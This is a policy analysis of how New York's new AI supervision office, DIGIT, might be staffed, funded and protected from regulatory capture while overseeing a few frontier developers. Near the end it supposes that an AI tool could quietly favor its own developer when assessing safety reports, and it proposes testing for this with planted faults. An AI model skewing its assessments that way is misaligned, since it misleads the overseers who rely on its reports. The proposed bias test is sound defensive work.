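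Announcing the centre, Hochul said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". Researchers can check a company's claims about models that are on sale, but they would still depend on the developer's cooperation to check claims about models it uses only internally. DIGIT may share confidential reports with other government bodies, but many of these researchers work for private universities, so lawyers would first have to settle who could read what. The researchers should have to disclose any grants, consulting fees or free computing they get from developers.

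### Testers in London and Washington

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can hire people who understand frontier models. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Most of its technical recruits could expect salaries between £65,000 and £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what developers pay. Anthropic was advertising research engineering jobs in the United States at more than $300,000 a year, excluding shares.

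The institute nevertheless attracted senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It could offer them early access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and a chance to influence government policy. DIGIT's weak legal powers also make recruitment harder, because it has no unreleased models to offer and good machine-learning researchers are unlikely to take a large pay cut for a job reading quarterly summaries.

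The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. According to StateScoop, the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000.

Both bodies test what models can do, mostly with the developer's agreement, but neither supervises companies. They do not check whether a company has repaired its access controls, and they cannot order it to do so. A supervisor needs staff to test models and staff to check repairs. The second group would be much easier to find, because cybersecurity examiners already do that work. DIGIT could pay an outside institute to test models while its own examiners concentrated on the companies.

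State pay would still be a problem for the few technical experts DIGIT needed in-house. The 2025–26 proposal gave DFS $227 million for salaries, an average of at most about $158,000 per post. DFS also planned to spend $18 million on the equivalent of 58 full-time consultants, or about $312,000 each. A consultant's price includes overheads, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller, but DFS is evidently used to paying more for outside skills. Paying an employee $300,000 would be more awkward politically, because the governor's salary is $250,000.

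### How many people would five developers need?

Suppose the RAISE Act covers five companies and DIGIT reviews only the documents the Act requires. The volumes and times below are guesses that assume someone reads each document properly and asks questions about it.

| Work for one developer | Number a year | Staff days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal risk | 4 | 15 | 60 |
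| Framework and revisions | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| Transparency reports | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Incident reports and follow-up | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Registration, levy and correspondence | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | | | 290 |

Supervising five developers would take 1,450 days of work a year, or about seven people working 220 days each. Another ten people could write rules, give legal advice, handle reports from the public, produce the annual report and run the office.

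The alternative is to give each developer a dedicated team the size of the Federal Reserve's in 2014, plus 30% for shared specialists and support staff. This assumes a higher cost per person because the teams need more technical skill.

| | Paper review | Dedicated teams |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assigned to developers | 7 | 75 to 100 |
| Shared staff | 10 | 23 to 30 |
| Total staff | 17 | 98 to 130 |
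| Assumed cost per person, including benefits and overheads | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly cost | About $4.3 million | $39 million to $52 million |

These figures leave out the cost of computing for model tests.

On these assumptions, DIGIT's $10.4 million is more than enough for paper review. The remaining $6 million or so would pay for about 15 technical staff, or three per developer. The $21.2 million that Hochul requested would have paid for about eight per developer. So money probably won't limit DIGIT in 2027, unless it gets other large duties. It will be short of experienced people and will have no legal right to send them anywhere.

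The assumption of ten incident reports is the least certain. If New York adopted a broader definition of an incident and each developer filed 100 a year, DIGIT would need about 16 more people, nearly doubling the staff of the paper-review office. A short form for minor incidents, which might take half a day to check, would avoid most of that increase.

### Capture through jobs

Hiring enough supervisors does not guarantee that they will be tough. Regulatory capture can lead them to go easy on a company because they hope to work there or because they have come to see things as the company does.

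Evidence from finance on the "revolving door" between regulators and industry is more reassuring than the practice's reputation suggests. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This fits the idea that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that they use jobs to reward leniency. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms defending clients against the agency had generally been tougher while at the SEC.

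Patent examiners are a worrying exception. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

AI supervision could resemble either case. A reputation for toughness does little harm to a bank examiner's job prospects, because there are thousands of banks and many of them want someone who knows what examiners look for. But an AI examiner who antagonizes one large developer may lose the chance of a job at a fifth of the best-paying employers in the field.

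Hiring from developers can also create conflicts of interest. Many of the people best qualified to examine a frontier developer have worked for one, and may still own shares in it worth far more than a state salary. Federal bank examiners generally may not own bank shares. DIGIT could require recruits to sell theirs, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Barring a recruit from examining their former employer is easier, but in an office that supervises five developers, it would exclude that recruit from a fifth of the work.

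### Capture through outlook

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He described a culture that deferred to the banks and put too much weight on consensus. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

Even honest examiners can lose their independence, because they learn how a complicated business works from the people who run it and pick up their view of which risks are serious. AI examiners would be especially exposed because so much knowledge about frontier models exists only inside the developers. If a safety team says that an odd result was a quirk of the test, an examiner may have nobody outside the company to ask.

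If a supervisor hired only people who already distrust the companies, developers would tell them as little as possible, and courts might take their findings less seriously. A team that included a former developer employee, a bank examiner and an academic critic would probably argue more, which is useful.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed the OCC's defences against capture in *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). It concluded that the OCC had relevant policies but could do better, including in how it documented supervisory decisions and handled conflicts of interest. Documentation matters because, if a draft finding is dropped after a meeting with the bank, reviewers need a written reason to tell whether the bank had a good answer or was merely persuasive.

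### Which remedies suit five companies?

Wills proposes several remedies for capture, including rotating supervisors at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised. He also recommends examining the same issue at several companies, having outsiders review supervisors' work, and appointing someone to argue the opposite case.

Rotating examiners between developers keeps them from growing too close to a developer's staff, but it also loses some of their knowledge of that developer. Five years is a long posting in an industry that replaces its models within months, so two or three years might be better, with one or two people moving at a time. Rotation won't help if examiners become too sympathetic to the whole industry, because they will only move from one developer to another.

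Cooling-off periods involve a harder trade-off. Federal law generally requires senior bank examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they recently oversaw. New York bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency for two years and from ever working on matters they handled there. A DIGIT employee could still take a job at a developer, provided they took no part in its dealings with DIGIT.

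A longer ban would close this gap but deter recruits, particularly young researchers with few other places to do the same work. The state could pay them during the ban. One year of paid leave after three years of service would add a third to the cost of each year worked, or about $2 million a year for a team of 15 at $400,000 each. Paid leave seems worth the cost for team leaders, but probably not for everyone.

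Comparing companies takes the fewest resources of these remedies and is probably the most useful. DIGIT could ask all five developers how quickly they remove a departing employee's access to model weights, then have one group of examiners read all the answers. If the team at one company had accepted a delay that the other four teams rejected, that team would have to explain why. The comparison fails only if every developer has the same weakness and every team has got used to it.

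A second reviewer who had never met the company's staff could catch some of those cases by reading a sample of files, including findings that the team had dropped or closed. Tarullo argues that supervisors worry more about displeasing their superiors than about a bank's failure, so the reviewer should not report to the team's superiors. Staff from California or Illinois could do the review once the states had agreed on confidentiality. State and federal examiners already check each other's work in a similar way by taking turns examining many banks.

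### Depending on a levy from five firms

Fees on developers pay for DIGIT, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The fees don't protect the office's funding, because legislators still decide how much it can spend, and they halved its budget request.

DFS's older divisions also depend on industry money. The 2025–26 budget proposal allocated $126.6 million to its banking programme, all from special revenue funds, according to PEF. But that programme oversees many firms, so no single one matters much to its budget, whereas DIGIT may have only five firms paying into its budget.

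Split equally among five developers, the $10.4 million levy comes to about $2.1 million each. That is about 0.004% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, and is unlikely to strain its finances, but it is 0.4% for one at the Act's $500 million threshold. Charging developers in proportion to revenue would be fairer to small companies but would make DIGIT more dependent on big ones. If one developer paid 60% of the total and then stopped, the others would have to pay two and a half times as much to raise the same amount.

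Unlike a bank, which can change supervisors by switching charters, an AI developer would have to give up its New York customers, and a levy of this size would not make that worthwhile. A developer is more likely to refuse to pay and go to court over the meaning of "pro rata". DIGIT could prepare by publishing its formula early and, if legislators agreed, keeping a year's costs in reserve. The reserve would also let DIGIT pursue its largest payer without putting its next payroll at risk.

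### AI tools for supervisors

AI could let a small office do more. In *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper, Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) argue that hiring many more supervisors is unrealistic in most countries. They recommend using AI to collect, check and compare data, so that people have more time for judgement. Adoption was still limited when they wrote, and the newest class of tools, which includes generative AI, made up only 7.6% of the supervisory technology in use.

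Asrow introduced DFS's first policy on staff use of AI at the end of 2025, covering supervision, research and investigations. Employees can test tools after a review and approval process.

DIGIT will need such tools because the developers have them. A company can now produce a 400-page summary of its internal risks in an afternoon, and 17 people could not read many of those carefully. A model could list every change since the last version, find promises without evidence and draft questions for the developer.

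Dohotaru and colleagues warn that AI brings little benefit when a supervisor's data are patchy or inconsistent, and many supervisors still collect reports by email. Language models handle messy documents much better than older software did, so the warning matters less for reading documents. It still applies to comparing developers, because no tool can compare five developers on a figure that only two have reported. DIGIT can avoid this problem by setting a standard format before the first quarterly summaries arrive.

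The paper also predicts that people will keep making the critical decisions, even in the long term. This already looks like a cautious forecast of what AI will be able to do. But requiring people to make these decisions is a sound rule for a public agency, because a developer that disputes a finding is entitled to question the official who made it.

The most capable tools come from the companies DIGIT will oversee, and buying those tools creates several problems. A vendor could learn what DIGIT is investigating from the questions DIGIT's staff type in, or see a competitor's confidential safety reports. A model's assessments might also be too favorable to its own developer, whether or not anyone intended that. And if DIGIT's work led to restrictions on a model, the office might lose a tool it relied on, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

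DIGIT could avoid the leaks by running a model with published weights on state computers, perhaps Empire AI's, though that model might be less capable. For documents that are already public, DIGIT could give the same task to models from two developers and have a person check wherever the answers differ.

It should also test the tools for bias. Staff could plant the same ten faults in realistic but invented safety reports, put a different developer's name on each copy, and count how many faults a model finds in each. Ten faults would be too few to prove much, so staff would have to repeat the test many times, and again whenever the vendor updated the model.
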